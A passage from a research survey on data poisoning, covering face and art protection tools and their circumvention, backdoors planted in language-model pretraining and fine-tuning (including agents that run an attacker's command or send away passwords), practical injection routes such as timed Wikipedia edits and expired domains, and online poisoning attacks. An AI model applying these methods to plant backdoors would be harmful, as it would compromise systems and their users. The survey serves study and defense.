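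It is less certain that new methods will keep breaking old tools, and the face experiments are weaker evidence for this than they look. Fawkes 0.3 failed against every extractor except WebFace, the one it uses to design its changes. Some of the extractors it failed against were older than the tool, so its failure shows that its changes transfer poorly to other extractors, rather than that facial recognition has improved. Fawkes 1.0 came out a month after MagFace, and LowKey came out in the same month as CLIP, so these pairs don't test an older tool against a newer method. MagFace was newer than LowKey, but LowKey held up against it.

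In a separate experiment covering a longer period, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues altered ordinary pictures to fool four networks from around 2015, then tested later networks on them. A network from December 2015 correctly classified 8% of the altered pictures and 76% of the unaltered ones, while one from October 2020 correctly classified 57% and 83%. Progress was uneven, and one network from 2019 got only 26% of the altered pictures right. But the company can choose any available model and needs only one that works. Although the altered pictures were attacks on trained models rather than poison, the difference matters little here because a stored face photo also passes through an already trained extractor.

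Users might be able to defeat a company that adapts to the tool. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues suggested in a footnote that each user's tool could draw on secret randomness, so that a model trained to resist one person's alterations would not resist another's. This resembles the learner hiding which examples it will use, but here the poisoner has the secret. Not just any randomness is enough, since the original Fawkes already picked its target from a random set of candidates and the retrained extractor resisted it anyway. Nobody had designed a tool with the right kind of randomness, and even a successful one would be vulnerable to a company that waits for a better extractor, which may be unaffected by all such small changes, whatever the secret.

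In 2020, Clearview's chief executive suggested that the company could train on photos altered with Fawkes to get around the tool. Ben Zhao, one of its creators, replied through UChicago CS, his university's computer science department, that such training "does not work against a poisoning attack", because the company would not know which of its photos people had altered. But the company can alter photos itself and train on those, as Radiya-Dixit and colleagues did. The photos it has already collected also no longer change, which makes its task easier than ordinary adversarial training, in which the attack changes along with the model.

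Zhao also expected a user's altered photos to outnumber the old ones over time. The proportion matters less for a system that needs only one good match. A company could also use only photos from before 2020, when nobody had these tools. Even in his team's tests, which trained a classifier on everyone's photos, the protection rate fell below 39% once more than 15% of a user's photos were unaltered.

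In early 2021, the Fawkes team reported signs that Microsoft's system had been trained against their tool, and they released a fix, according to BGR's *This Free App Protects Your Photos From Facial Recognition* (2026). The fix could protect only photos that people had not yet posted. The team last updated Fawkes in May 2022, after more than 840,000 downloads, and it was still available in early 2026.

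Fawkes's creators later accepted much of the criticism. Shan and colleagues had already written in 2020 that Fawkes was not future-proof. Wenger went further in *Reclaiming Data Agency in the Age of Ubiquitous Machine Learning* (2023), writing that faces barely change, that a company can try to break the protection as often as it likes, and that ordinary progress in facial recognition could be enough to defeat it. She thought no existing tool offered lasting protection, but she still considered corrupting a company's stored photos promising, especially if online platforms altered their users' photos for them.

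### Newer tools for faces

Researchers still mostly test new tools against existing systems. *Personalized Face Privacy Protection From a Single Image* (2026), for example, presents a tool that tailors alterations to each person. The paper reports a success rate of up to 97.9% on one of six recognition models, but this does not show that the alterations would work against other models.

Many published success rates may be too high even for existing systems. Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın (2026), in *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold*, examined 13 tools from 2021 to 2026. A real system finds the face, rotates and scales it to a standard position, and crops the photo, but most tests of these tools shrank the whole photo or cut out a rough box around the face. When Parlayıcı and colleagues put the same altered photos through a realistic system, the success rate of a standard method fell from 54.8%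 to 24.3%, while that of their own stronger method fell only from 92.9% to 86.0%.

They could restore most of the lost protection by including the alignment step when designing the changes, as LowKey had done in 2021. This raised protection by 24 to 58 percentage points on a commercial system and on three extractors not used in the design. Better tools are therefore possible, but they don't help users who have already posted photos altered with the weaker ones. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues had made things easier for the tools in this respect, because all their photos were already aligned.

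Altered photos may also reveal more than their users expect. *Realistic Face Reconstruction from Facial Embeddings via Diffusion Models* (2026) describes an attack that rebuilds a face from its stored features. When the features came from Fawkes-altered photos, the recognition model MobileFace still often matched the rebuilt face to the right person, so the features must have kept a good deal of information about that person's identity.

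### Artists' pictures

Artists face a similar problem when someone trains an image generator on a few of their pictures to copy their style. Glaze, which Shan and others released in March 2023, alters a picture so that a generator trained on it learns a different style. Mist and Anti-DreamBooth also disrupt this training. With all three tools, the artist publishes first and the copyist chooses the training method afterwards.

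Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) showed in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* that copyists did not need new techniques. Using a different standard training script substantially weakened Glaze. Another method added random noise to the protected pictures and then ran them through a tool that enlarges and cleans up images. The researchers tested four such methods on the work of ten artists and asked people to compare the copies with ones made from unprotected art. All three protection tools were easy to get around, and the best copies were as good as those from unprotected pictures. Updated versions of Glaze and Mist did no better. The Glaze team then released version 2.1 to stop these methods, but the update could not protect pictures that copyists had already downloaded.

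In *Protecting and Empowering Stakeholders in Today's AI Ecosystem*, Shan (2025) argued that art is easier to protect than faces. A recognition system outputs a single name, which a small remaining effect of the alteration may not change, while a generator's output can shift gradually, so even a slight mixture of styles may spoil a copy. When Shan tried Radiya-Dixit and colleagues' retraining method against Glaze, artists still judged the protection successful at least 88.7% of the time, partly because the retraining made the copies worse. Glaze also had an 87.2% success rate when only a quarter of an artist's pictures were protected.

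Art and faces do differ, but these figures cover only the methods Shan tried. When Shan compressed the pictures and then enlarged them, artists still rated the protection successful 85.3% of the time. Hönig and colleagues replaced the compression with random noise, and the protection largely failed. A protection with a high success rate against one copying method can therefore fail when the copyist changes that method slightly.

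Both of the company's strategies against Fawkes have since appeared in attacks on art protection. LightShed (2025) adapts to the tools. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) explains that LightShed trains a network to reconstruct the alteration in a picture and then subtracts it. This works on Glaze because the alterations are more regular than the pictures themselves. But *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) reports that LightShed fails against Mist.

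The same 2026 paper tested the waiting strategy with GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model. In 87% to 100% of comparisons, people judged GPT-4o's pictures closer to the intended subject than those from LightShed or the noise-and-enlarge method. GPT-4o was not built to defeat these tools, and it became available after artists had protected and published their work.

The argument against lasting protection therefore also applies to art, but an artist may not need protection for as long. More than 81% of the artists Shan surveyed said their style had changed over their careers, and half of those worried less about theft of their old styles. A tool that works for a few years has some value for them, whereas an adult's face will be almost the same when the protection fails. Established artists with a stable style are worse off because copyists can use pictures from before Glaze existed.

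Poison can also damage a model before anyone finds a remedy. Nightshade, another of Shan's tools, tries to damage the generator instead of hiding a style. Fifty altered pictures had a high probability of making one popular generator draw a cow when asked for a car. A later cleaning method would help the company train its next model, but it would not recover the cost of the spoiled one. LightShed can remove alterations like Nightshade's before training, so a careful company could avoid the damage. It would still have to pay for the cleaning, and that expense could serve Nightshade's purpose, which is to discourage companies from using pictures without permission.

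## Documents planted in language-model training data

Developers build language models in two stages, and attackers can try to poison the data used in either one. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous collection of text, much of it from the web. In post-training, the developer turns the model into an assistant using much smaller sets of example conversations and human ratings. Pretraining is the easier target for an outsider, because anyone can publish text on the web.

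An attacker who plants documents in language-model training data plays the static game and usually knows less than the gray-box non-adaptive attacker. The attacker doesn't know exactly which pages the developer collected, which ones the filters removed or what training settings the developer used, and months may pass before a model appears. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests an attacker who doesn't know the model's architecture or how it splits text into tokens, and who can't choose when in training the planted documents appear.

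Most of the experiments plant a backdoor triggered by a piece of text, such as a rare string of characters. Researchers measure how often the planted behaviour appears with the trigger and how often the model behaves normally without it. Ordinary safety tests can easily miss a backdoor because they are unlikely to include the trigger.

### A share of the data or a number of documents

Zhang and colleagues let their attacker supply 0.1% of the training data. They trained models with between 604 million and 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, then turned them into chatbots. Three of the four attacks still had a measurable effect. One made the model write gibberish after a trigger, another made it repeat a private prompt after a trigger, and the third made it favour a product or a false fact without a trigger. The fourth, a trigger meant to make the model comply with harmful requests,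 failed. The models could not answer such requests coherently even before safety training. The gibberish attack worked even when the attacker supplied only 0.001% of the data.

If an attacker always needs to poison 0.1% of the training data, poisoning a large model is a huge task, because the attacker must plant a billion tokens for every trillion. However, Zhang and colleagues trained all their models on the same amount of text, so their experiment could not show whether an attacker needs a fixed share of the data or a fixed number of documents.

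In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) varied the number of poisoned documents separately from the amount of training data. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using the common ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter. For the two smaller sizes they also tried half and double that amount, so the datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They placed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random in the data and repeated each combination with three seeds, for a total of 72 models.

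The poisoned documents trained the models to write gibberish after a trigger. The researchers measured the effect by perplexity, which is higher for less predictable text. A rise of 50 meant noticeably garbled output. At every model size, 250 documents raised perplexity by more than 200. The attack failed with 100 documents. The largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet they learned the backdoor after seeing about the same number of poisoned documents.

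The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000. The table compares that fixed number with the earlier assumption of a fixed 0.1% share. Nobody has tested the last row, which only extends the arithmetic to a much larger dataset.

| Training data | Documents needed for a 0.1% share | Share made up by 250 documents |
|---|---|---|
| 12 billion tokens (600-million-parameter model) | about 7,100 | 0.0035% |
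| 260 billion tokens (13-billion-parameter model) | about 155,000 | 0.00016% |
| 10 trillion tokens | about 6 million | 0.000004% |

Zhang and colleagues' results are also consistent with a fixed number of poisoned documents. Their lowest clearly successful rate, 0.001% of 100 billion tokens, is a million tokens, or about 600 documents of this length. The next rate down would correspond to about 60 documents. Souly and colleagues' threshold of between 100 and 250 documents falls within that range. The agreement is only rough, because the two studies used different document formats and Zhang and colleagues measured the effect after post-training.

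Clean text probably does so little to dilute a backdoor because it almost never contains the trigger, so it doesn't teach the model to respond to the trigger in any other way. An attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything has no such advantage. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained models on data with a share $\varepsilon$ of corrupted text and measured the relative rise in perplexity on clean text. It roughly followed

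$$\Delta(\varepsilon) \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}.$$

For this goal, the damage depends on the poisoned share of the dataset, $\varepsilon$. If the attacker plants a fixed number of documents and the dataset doubles, $\varepsilon$ halves and the damage falls by a factor of $2^a$. Halder and colleagues proved that $a$ is normally 2 when training responds smoothly to the poison, so cutting the share to a tenth would cut the damage to a hundredth. The exponents they measured in language models were not whole numbers and changed with model size and the length of training.

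### Order, density and fine-tuning

An attacker who plants documents cannot choose when in training the model sees them. To test whether this matters, Souly and colleagues resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from halfway through its pretraining, adding poisoned examples. The backdoor made the model switch from English to German after a trigger. Poisoned examples made up 10%, 25% or 50% of each poisoned batch, and every batch, every second batch or every fifth batch was poisoned.

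Success still depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had trained on. Concentrating them in fewer batches made them less effective, perhaps because the attack requires a certain number of successive training steps on poisoned data. A real attacker would rarely face this problem, since a few hundred documents scattered through billions of tokens seldom end up in the same batch.

The attacker doesn't know the random seed that sets the order of the training data, but knowing it would not help if the same documents work in almost any order. How long the backdoor lasts may still depend on when the poisoned documents appear in training. When Souly and colleagues continued training on clean text alone, the backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had arranged the poisoned documents. They tested too few arrangements to explain the differences.

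They found much the same in fine-tuning. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an openly published model, to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger followed them. Increasing the data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples the backdoor needed. They repeated the experiment with GPT-3.5-turbo, a closed OpenAI model that customers can fine-tune through an online service. For the German backdoor on that model, success passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total. With $n$ examples, $\beta$ of them poisoned, the results roughly fit

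$$\text{success rate} = \left(\frac{2}{n}\right)^{c^{\beta}}, \qquad c \approx 0.9.$$

For a success rate of 80%, this gives

$$\beta = \frac{\ln\!\big(\ln(n/2)\,/\,\ln 1.25\big)}{\ln(1/c)}.$$

Going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raises the required $\beta$ by only about 17%, whatever the value of $c$. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas would also fit, so this one is unreliable for much larger datasets.

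The training settings mattered far more than the amount of clean data. On GPT-3.5-turbo, the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success fell from 90 to 20 when the researchers made the training steps 16 times as large. On Llama, a backdoor learned at the start of fine-tuning mostly disappeared by the end, after the model had trained on enough clean data. An attacker who doesn't know the settings can allow for small training steps by supplying more poison, but extra poison helps less against later clean training. Enough of that training cut the backdoor's success rate almost to zero, however many poisoned examples the model had seen.

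### Harder behaviours and later training

Souly and colleagues did not show that 250 documents could plant a more harmful behaviour during pretraining, that the number stays constant beyond 13 billion parameters, or that the backdoors would survive realistic post-training. They roughly imitated safety training by teaching the model to answer German questions in English, and the results suggested that some backdoors would not survive. A hundred such examples cut the backdoor's success rate on GPT-3.5-turbo to below 30%, and similar training almost eliminated the backdoor from Pythia. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that teaching a model to write gibberish is very different from teaching it to steal data.

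Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more harmful behaviour and fuller post-training. Their models were agents that run commands on a user's computer, and the backdoor made them run the attacker's command. The researchers trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% was poison. They then post-trained them on clean example answers and on human preferences between answers, and used reinforcement learning on command-line tasks.

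The backdoor survived all three. With a trigger that occurs naturally in some users' folder names, the attack succeeded on 92.7% of prompts for the largest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 13.1% for the smallest. With a rare string as the trigger, the success rates were 10.5%, 4.0% and 2.1%. Without the trigger, the agents almost never ran the command, and they did about as well as unpoisoned agents on ordinary tasks.

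These success rates are higher than the chance of success on a single attempt, because a prompt counts as a success if the agent runs the command in at least one of 32 attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success is $1-(1-p)^{32}$. If all prompts are equally vulnerable, a rate of 92.7% requires only $p \approx 8\%$. The measure makes sense for an attacker who will get many chances, but a single user who encounters the trigger once faces a smaller risk.

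In Hu and colleagues' experiments, the attack's success rate on the largest model stayed above zero even when the poison made up 0.0005% of the data. That is 500,000 tokens, close to the 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. But a success rate above zero is a much weaker result than a reliable backdoor, so harder behaviours may well need more documents. Hu and colleagues trained every model on the same amount of text, so their results do not show whether the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant as the data grow.

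*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) varied the amounts of poisoned and clean data separately to test a backdoor that makes an agent secretly send away a user's passwords. The attacker publishes the fine-tuned model and controls the whole process. In 161 fine-tuning runs on a model with 4 billion parameters, the backdoor never worked reliably with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49% of the data. It usually worked with about 1,000 or more. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data, but the number needed was much larger than in Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning tests.

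The share of poisoned examples did affect whether the backdoor stayed hidden. When poisoned examples did not outnumber clean ones, 31 of 36 successfully poisoned models showed the backdoor behaviour on at most 2% of requests without the trigger. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, only 7 of 27 models stayed within that limit. Clean data can therefore help the attacker, because the model learns from them when not to produce the behaviour. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports that diluting poisoned fine-tuning data can make the poison stronger in small open models.

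### Getting documents into the data

All these experiments place the poison directly in the training set. In practice, an attacker must first get the poison collected, and knowing how dataset builders gather their text helps with this. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) studied two weaknesses in that process in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*.

One way to plant text in training data is to edit a Wikipedia article just before it is copied into a snapshot. Developers usually train on these snapshots of the whole site, which Wikipedia makes on a published schedule. Volunteers remove most vandalism quickly, but an edit that is live when the article is copied stays in that snapshot even if someone reverses it minutes later. Wikipedia copies articles in a regular order, and Carlini and colleagues could predict when an article would be copied to within about 30 minutes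 in most cases. They estimated from past edits, without making any themselves, that 6.5% of well-timed malicious edits to English Wikipedia would get into a snapshot.

Zhang and colleagues calculated that an attacker could control up to 0.27% of a typical open training set this way, since 4.3% of the set comes from Wikipedia. If 250 documents are enough, the attacker needs far less than that, but at a 6.5% success rate, getting 250 into a snapshot would still take about 3,800 edits. Edit limits and bans on suspicious accounts would make that difficult. Repeated edits to the same articles might do better than the estimate.

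The other weakness affects image datasets that list web addresses instead of storing the pictures. When a domain name expires, anyone can buy it and put different pictures at the same addresses. For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, a set of 400 million captioned pictures. Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that someone had already done this to two such datasets and found none.

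Neither attack requires any knowledge of a model. The Wikipedia attacker does get feedback, but it is about the collection process, since past snapshots show when each article was copied. Attackers can also check a public snapshot for their planted text and, if it is missing, try again before the next one. Snapshots don't show what a developer's filters will remove later. If only a tenth of the planted documents survive filtering, the attacker must plant 2,500 to end up with 250, and if the filter catches every document of that type, no number is enough. Zhang and colleagues thought filters might catch gibberish but would probably miss poison in ordinary English.

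Defenders can make snapshot timing harder to exploit. If Wikipedia copied its articles in random order over 24 hours, and malicious edits lasted 2.5 hours on average, a randomly timed edit would miss the snapshot about 90% of the time. Wikipedia could also hold each snapshot for a day and apply corrections from trusted editors before releasing it. For picture datasets, the publisher can include a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from each file, so users can detect any change. Six of the ten datasets that Carlini and colleagues examined adopted these hashes. However, checking hashes also rejects files with harmless changes. In one older dataset, only 1.1 million of the 2.9 million pictures still online matched their original files.

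General web crawls are harder to protect because they have no trusted original version and no editors who check changes, and a legitimate page may change completely between visits. Developers can still inspect their data and models after the planter has acted, much as a facial-recognition company can choose its method after people post altered photos. Zhang and colleagues suggested that developers also plant harmless backdoors of their own, to measure how much poison it takes for a backdoor to persist through their whole training process.

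### Text that exposes other people's secrets

Poison can also make a model reveal someone else's data. *Loss Landscape Poisoning* (Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues, 2026) studied an attacker who wants a secret, such as a social security number, from a training record it has never seen. The attacker knows the record's format and adds decoys in the same format with random numbers. The attack raises the model's loss on the decoys, while the victim's normal training lowers the loss on the true number. The model memorises the true number as a special case, and the attacker can then get it by querying the trained model.

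In the study, the white-box adaptive attacker interferes with training directly, reversing the training signal on the decoys so that each step raises the model's loss on them. The gray-box non-adaptive attacker can only supply text, so it uses gradient matching on a surrogate model with the victim's architecture to design text that will have the same effect through ordinary training. Both attacks targeted 100 secrets at once.

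When the attacker interfered directly, each of the nine language models tested assigned a probability above 50% to at least 99 of the 100 secrets. Before the attack, each did so for at most one. The attacker who only supplied text extracted up to 86% of the secrets. If secrets with a probability above 10% are also counted, that attacker extracted up to 100%, compared with at most 15% without an attack.

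The difference between these attackers is weak evidence of how much seeing the parameters helps, because the stronger attacker also changes how the model trains, which NIST calls model poisoning. The tested models also went through their data 20 times, which gave them far more opportunity to memorise a record than a single pass would.

More poison did not always strengthen the attack. In one test of the text-only attack, the model assigned the secret a probability of 0.09 with 50 decoys and 0.44 with 100, but 500 or 1,000 decoys weakened the attack by pushing the loss on nearby numbers too high. An attacker who doesn't know how the victim trains therefore has to estimate the right amount of poison from a surrogate, and that estimate may be wrong if the victim uses different settings. With a backdoor, the attacker can often add extra poison to be safe.

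Differential privacy stopped the model from producing the secrets directly, but Al Mamun and colleagues could still recover them by checking how the model's loss changed around each candidate number. Adding enough noise to prevent that also made the model much less useful. The loss-based method requires a service that reveals the loss on text the attacker supplies, and many public chatbots do not reveal it.

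### What the parameters would add

An attacker who plants web pages to poison a new model has no parameters to inspect beforehand. But when a company fine-tunes an openly published base model, an attacker who can tamper with the fine-tuning data can download the same model to learn the exact parameters from which training starts. The attacker still doesn't know the company's other training examples, training settings or random seed.

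With the published parameters, the attacker can fine-tune its own copies on similar data to find out how many poisoned examples are enough. These tests are most useful near the number at which the backdoor starts to work, where chance has a large effect. In Pallakonda and colleagues' experiments, four runs with the same amounts of data and different seeds produced backdoors that worked between 23% and 99.7% of the time. An attacker who saw this variation in its own tests would know to add more poisoned examples. An open base model also gives the attacker a surrogate with the right architecture, which Al Mamun and colleagues' text-only attacker needs.

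Attackers have planted simple backdoors, however, without any of this. Souly and colleagues used the same approach successfully on the open Llama model and the closed GPT-3.5-turbo. GPT-3.5-turbo needed more poisoned examples, but the researchers could not tell why because OpenAI's fine-tuning method is secret. Karlsen and Eilertsen (2025), in *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation*, fine-tuned two open models to sort security alerts, and included about 100 alerts that labeled one user's malicious activity "benign". Both models then dismissed every malicious alert from that user in the test. The attack used wrong labels and no information from the parameters. One of the models was an easy target, since it dismissed 71% of those alerts even after clean fine-tuning.

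Once a poisoned model is available, an attacker who planted documents can test the backdoor by typing in the trigger, without seeing the model's parameters. Access to the parameters would help mainly when the backdoor has almost worked. If the model produces the wanted behaviour once in 10,000 attempts, an attacker who sees only its answers would probably need thousands of tries to notice, while one with the parameters could calculate the probability of a particular answer directly. Either attacker could then plant more documents for the next version. If the developer trains that version from new random parameters, the old parameters no longer matter, but the earlier documents may still be in the training data.

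## A model updated one example at a time

In online learning, a model changes its parameters slightly after each example. A shop's recommender can update after each purchase, and a program that predicts share prices can update after each trade, whereas a language model's developer may take months to produce the next version. An attacker who can watch an online learner's parameters sees how each poisoned example changes them.

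One of the simplest online learners estimates an average. It keeps a single number $\theta$ and updates it with each new measurement $z$:

$$\theta \leftarrow 0.9\,\theta + 0.1\,z.$$

A measurement that arrived 22 updates ago counts about a tenth as much as the latest one, and poisoned measurements lose influence at the same rate. Online classifiers have more parameters, but they also take a small step with each example.

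### Poisoning as a Markov decision process

*Online Data Poisoning Attacks* (Zhang, Zhu and Lessard, 2019) models poisoning as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a cost for each step, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state from the current state and action alone. The attacker sits between the data source and the learner, and can alter each example before the learner receives it. The attacker knows the update rule $f$, the starting parameters and all the data so far, but not the future examples or the distribution $\mathcal{D}$ they come from. The parts of the process are as follows.

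- The state is the pair $(\theta_t, z_t)$, the current parameters and the clean example that has just arrived.
- The action is the altered example $a_t$ that the attacker passes on.
- The next parameters are $\theta_{t+1} = f(\theta_t, a_t)$, and the source draws the next example $z_{t+1}$ from $\mathcal{D}$.
- The cost of the step is $\lambda\, g_{\text{goal}}(\theta_t) + g_{\text{change}}(z_t, a_t)$.

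The goal cost measures how far the parameters are from what the attacker wants, for instance their distance from a chosen target. The change cost grows with the size of the alteration, and $\lambda$ sets how much the attacker cares about one relative to the other. This attacker may alter every example, so the price of large changes takes the place of a poisoning budget. It looks for the policy that minimises

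$$\mathbb{E} \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \big[\lambda\, g_{\text{goal}}(\theta_t) + g_{\text{change}}(z_t, a_t)\big],$$

where $\gamma$ is a number slightly below 1 that gives later costs less weight. (In reward poisoning, the attacker alters a learner's rewards instead of its examples.)

The attacker cannot calculate this expectation without knowing $\mathcal{D}$, so it estimates the distribution from the data and makes a new plan at every step:

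1. It adds the latest example to its record of past data.
2. It draws an imaginary stream of the next $h$ examples from that record.
3. Starting from the current parameters, it finds the alterations to those examples with the lowest total cost.
4. It carries out only the first alteration, waits for the next real example and starts again.

Engineers call this model predictive control and use it in cars, aircraft and chemical plants. Each plan is a fixed list, like the poison in a static game, but the attacker uses only the first entry.

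Zhang, Zhu and Lessard also proved a limit on what the attacker loses by not knowing the distribution. Let $\varepsilon$ be the total difference between the true and estimated probabilities, which can range from 0 to 2, and let $C$ be the largest possible cost of one step. An attacker who uses the best policy for the estimated distribution pays at most

$$\frac{\gamma\, C\, \varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

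more than one who knows the true distribution. The bound shrinks to zero as the estimate improves, but it is very loose. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the value used in their experiments, it equals $9{,}900\,C\varepsilon$, while no attacker can ever pay more than $100\,C$ in total. The bound therefore says nothing until $\varepsilon$ falls to about 0.01. If the data can take 100 different values, their formula for the sample size requires about 1.4 million observations to guarantee this with 95% confidence.

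### Greedy and all-knowing attackers

The attacks worked far better than the bound guarantees. In one experiment, the learner estimated the centres of two clusters of numbers, whose true centres were −1 and +1. Its estimates started at −2 and +2, and the attacker wanted to move them outward to −3 and +3. The table gives the total cost over 500 examples.

| Attacker | How it chooses each alteration | Total cost |
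|---|---|---|
| None | leaves the data alone | 3,643 |
| Greedy | minimises the cost of the current step | 3,372 |
| Re-planning | plans 100 steps ahead at every step | 1,265 |
| Learned policy | follows a policy found by reinforcement learning | 1,267 |
| All-knowing | knows every future example and plans the whole attack | 1,256 |

The greedy attacker could read the parameters at every step, yet it reduced the cost by only 7%. A single example barely moves the estimates, so the immediate penalty for a large alteration exceeds its immediate benefit. The re-planning attacker made large, heavily penalized changes early on to move the estimates to their targets, then small ones to keep them there. It achieved more than 99% of the all-knowing attacker's cost reduction.

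Zhang, Zhu and Lessard repeated the comparison on ten tasks with real data, five classification and five clustering. The re-planning attacker matched the all-knowing one on all seven tasks where it could look 80 steps ahead. On the other three, limited computing time forced it to look only 20 steps ahead, and the learned policy did better. The greedy attacker did little better than no attack on any task. In several of the classification tasks, the attackers who planned ahead did worse than no attack for roughly the first 50 steps and only later did better.

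The all-knowing attacker doesn't need feedback because the learner is deterministic. The re-planning attacker did almost as well by watching the data and parameters instead of knowing the future. But the experiments did not include an attacker who commits in advance without knowing the data, so they do not show how much worse that attacker would do.

### Knowing the order of the examples

Wang and Chaudhuri (2018), in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*, studied an attacker who knows the whole stream and its order, and may replace up to $K$ examples. They call this attacker white-box, but the attacker plays the static game, because all the changes are chosen before training. In their semi-online setting, only the classifier at the end of the stream matters, as when a company trains a model on a stream and then releases it. In the fully-online setting, the learner is in use throughout,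 and the attacker tries to maximize the total error over the stream.

The effect of an example on the final parameters passes through every later update. If the attacker's objective is $J(\theta_T)$, the chain rule gives the effect of example $i$ as

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z_i} = \frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta_T} \cdot \frac{\partial \theta_T}{\partial \theta_{T-1}} \cdots \frac{\partial \theta_{i+2}}{\partial \theta_{i+1}} \cdot \frac{\partial \theta_{i+1}}{\partial z_i}.$$

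For the running average, the last factor is 0.1 and the factor for each later update is 0.9. Ten poisoned measurements of +1 at the end of a stream with mean 0 raise the expected final estimate to 0.65. If the same ten measurements arrive 50 updates earlier, they raise it to only about 0.003.

Wang and Chaudhuri tried three ways of choosing which examples to change. One repeatedly picks the example with the largest effect, one looks for the best block of consecutive examples, and one changes a group at the start and then others at regular intervals to reinforce the effect. They tested these on streams of 400 examples from four datasets, including handwritten digits and spam. They compared them with a baseline that ignores the order of the stream, in which poison designed for ordinary training on a fixed dataset is put at random positions. The best of the three attacks lowered accuracy more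 than this baseline did, although none was very effective on the simplest dataset, a mixture of two clusters in a plane.

The best positions to attack depended on the goal and on the size of the learner's steps. When the steps stayed constant or shrank slowly, the semi-online attacks mostly changed examples near the end, while the fully-online attacks usually changed those at the beginning. When the steps shrank quickly, the best positions were at the beginning in both settings, because the first few examples largely determined the classifier. These learners were also the easiest to attack. Wang and Chaudhuri suggested using an average of many recent classifiers, so that no classifier depends on a few examples, but they did not test this.

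The two kinds of attacker also designed their poison differently, so the results do not isolate the value of knowing the order. Outsiders will seldom know the order of future examples. An attacker who watches the learner doesn't need to know the order of the examples already processed, because the current parameters reflect their effect.

### A running average in full

The running average is simple enough that we can calculate how much an attacker gains by watching training. Suppose the true mean is 0 and the clean measurements are independent with variance 1. Each measurement has a 5% chance of coming from the attacker, who may send any value within distance 1 of the true mean. An attacker who must choose all its values in advance does not know the clean data. We measure damage as the long-run average of $\theta^2$, the squared error of the estimate.

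Squaring the update rule and taking averages gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\theta_{\text{new}}^2] = 0.81\,\mathbb{E}[\theta^2] + 0.18\,\mathbb{E}[\theta z] + 0.01\,\mathbb{E}[z^2].$$

In the long run, $\mathbb{E}[\theta_{\text{new}}^2]$ and $\mathbb{E}[\theta^2]$ are the same number, $s$. The average of $z^2$ is 1 for clean data, and it stays at 1 if the attacker always sends +1 or −1. Therefore

$$s = \frac{0.01 + 0.18\,\mathbb{E}[\theta z]}{0.19}.$$

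The attacker can increase the error only through $\mathbb{E}[\theta z]$, which is larger when new measurements tend to fall on the same side of zero as the current estimate.

**No attack.** A clean measurement has mean 0 and does not depend on the estimate, so $\mathbb{E}[\theta z] = 0$ and

$$s = \frac{0.01}{0.19} \approx 0.0526.$$

**Poison fixed at +1.** The average measurement is now $0.05 \times 1 + 0.95 \times 0 = 0.05$, and the estimate settles around 0.05 as well. The poison does not respond to the estimate, so $\mathbb{E}[\theta z] = 0.05 \times 0.05 = 0.0025$ and

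$$s = \frac{0.01 + 0.18 \times 0.0025}{0.19} = 0.0550.$$

No committed plan does better than always pushing in one direction, which makes the attacker's own contribution to the estimate as large as possible. The clean data's contribution averages zero under every committed plan, so the attacker can't use it to increase the total.

**Poison that follows the estimate.** The adaptive attacker sends +1 when $\theta$ is positive and −1 when it is negative. For a poisoned measurement, $\theta z$ then equals $|\theta|$, so $\mathbb{E}[\theta z] = 0.05\,\mathbb{E}|\theta|$. If $\theta$ has a Gaussian distribution around zero, $\mathbb{E}|\theta| = \sqrt{2s/\pi} \approx 0.798\sqrt{s}$, and the equation becomes

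$$0.19\,s = 0.01 + 0.00718\sqrt{s}.$$

This equation is quadratic in $\sqrt{s}$. Its positive solution is $\sqrt{s} \approx 0.249$, which gives $s \approx 0.0620$. The Gaussian assumption is not exact, because the attacker pushes the estimate away from zero, but the error has little effect on the result.

The committed attacker adds about 0.0024 to the squared error, and the adaptive attacker adds about 0.0094, about four times as much. Neither amount is large compared with the existing error, which rises by 4.5% under the committed attack and 18% under the adaptive one.

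The ratio depends heavily on how much poison there is:

| Share of measurements poisoned | Error added by committed attacker | Error added by adaptive attacker | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.0018 | 19 |
| 5% | 0.0024 | 0.0094 | 4.0 |
| 10% | 0.0095 | 0.0204 | 2.2 |

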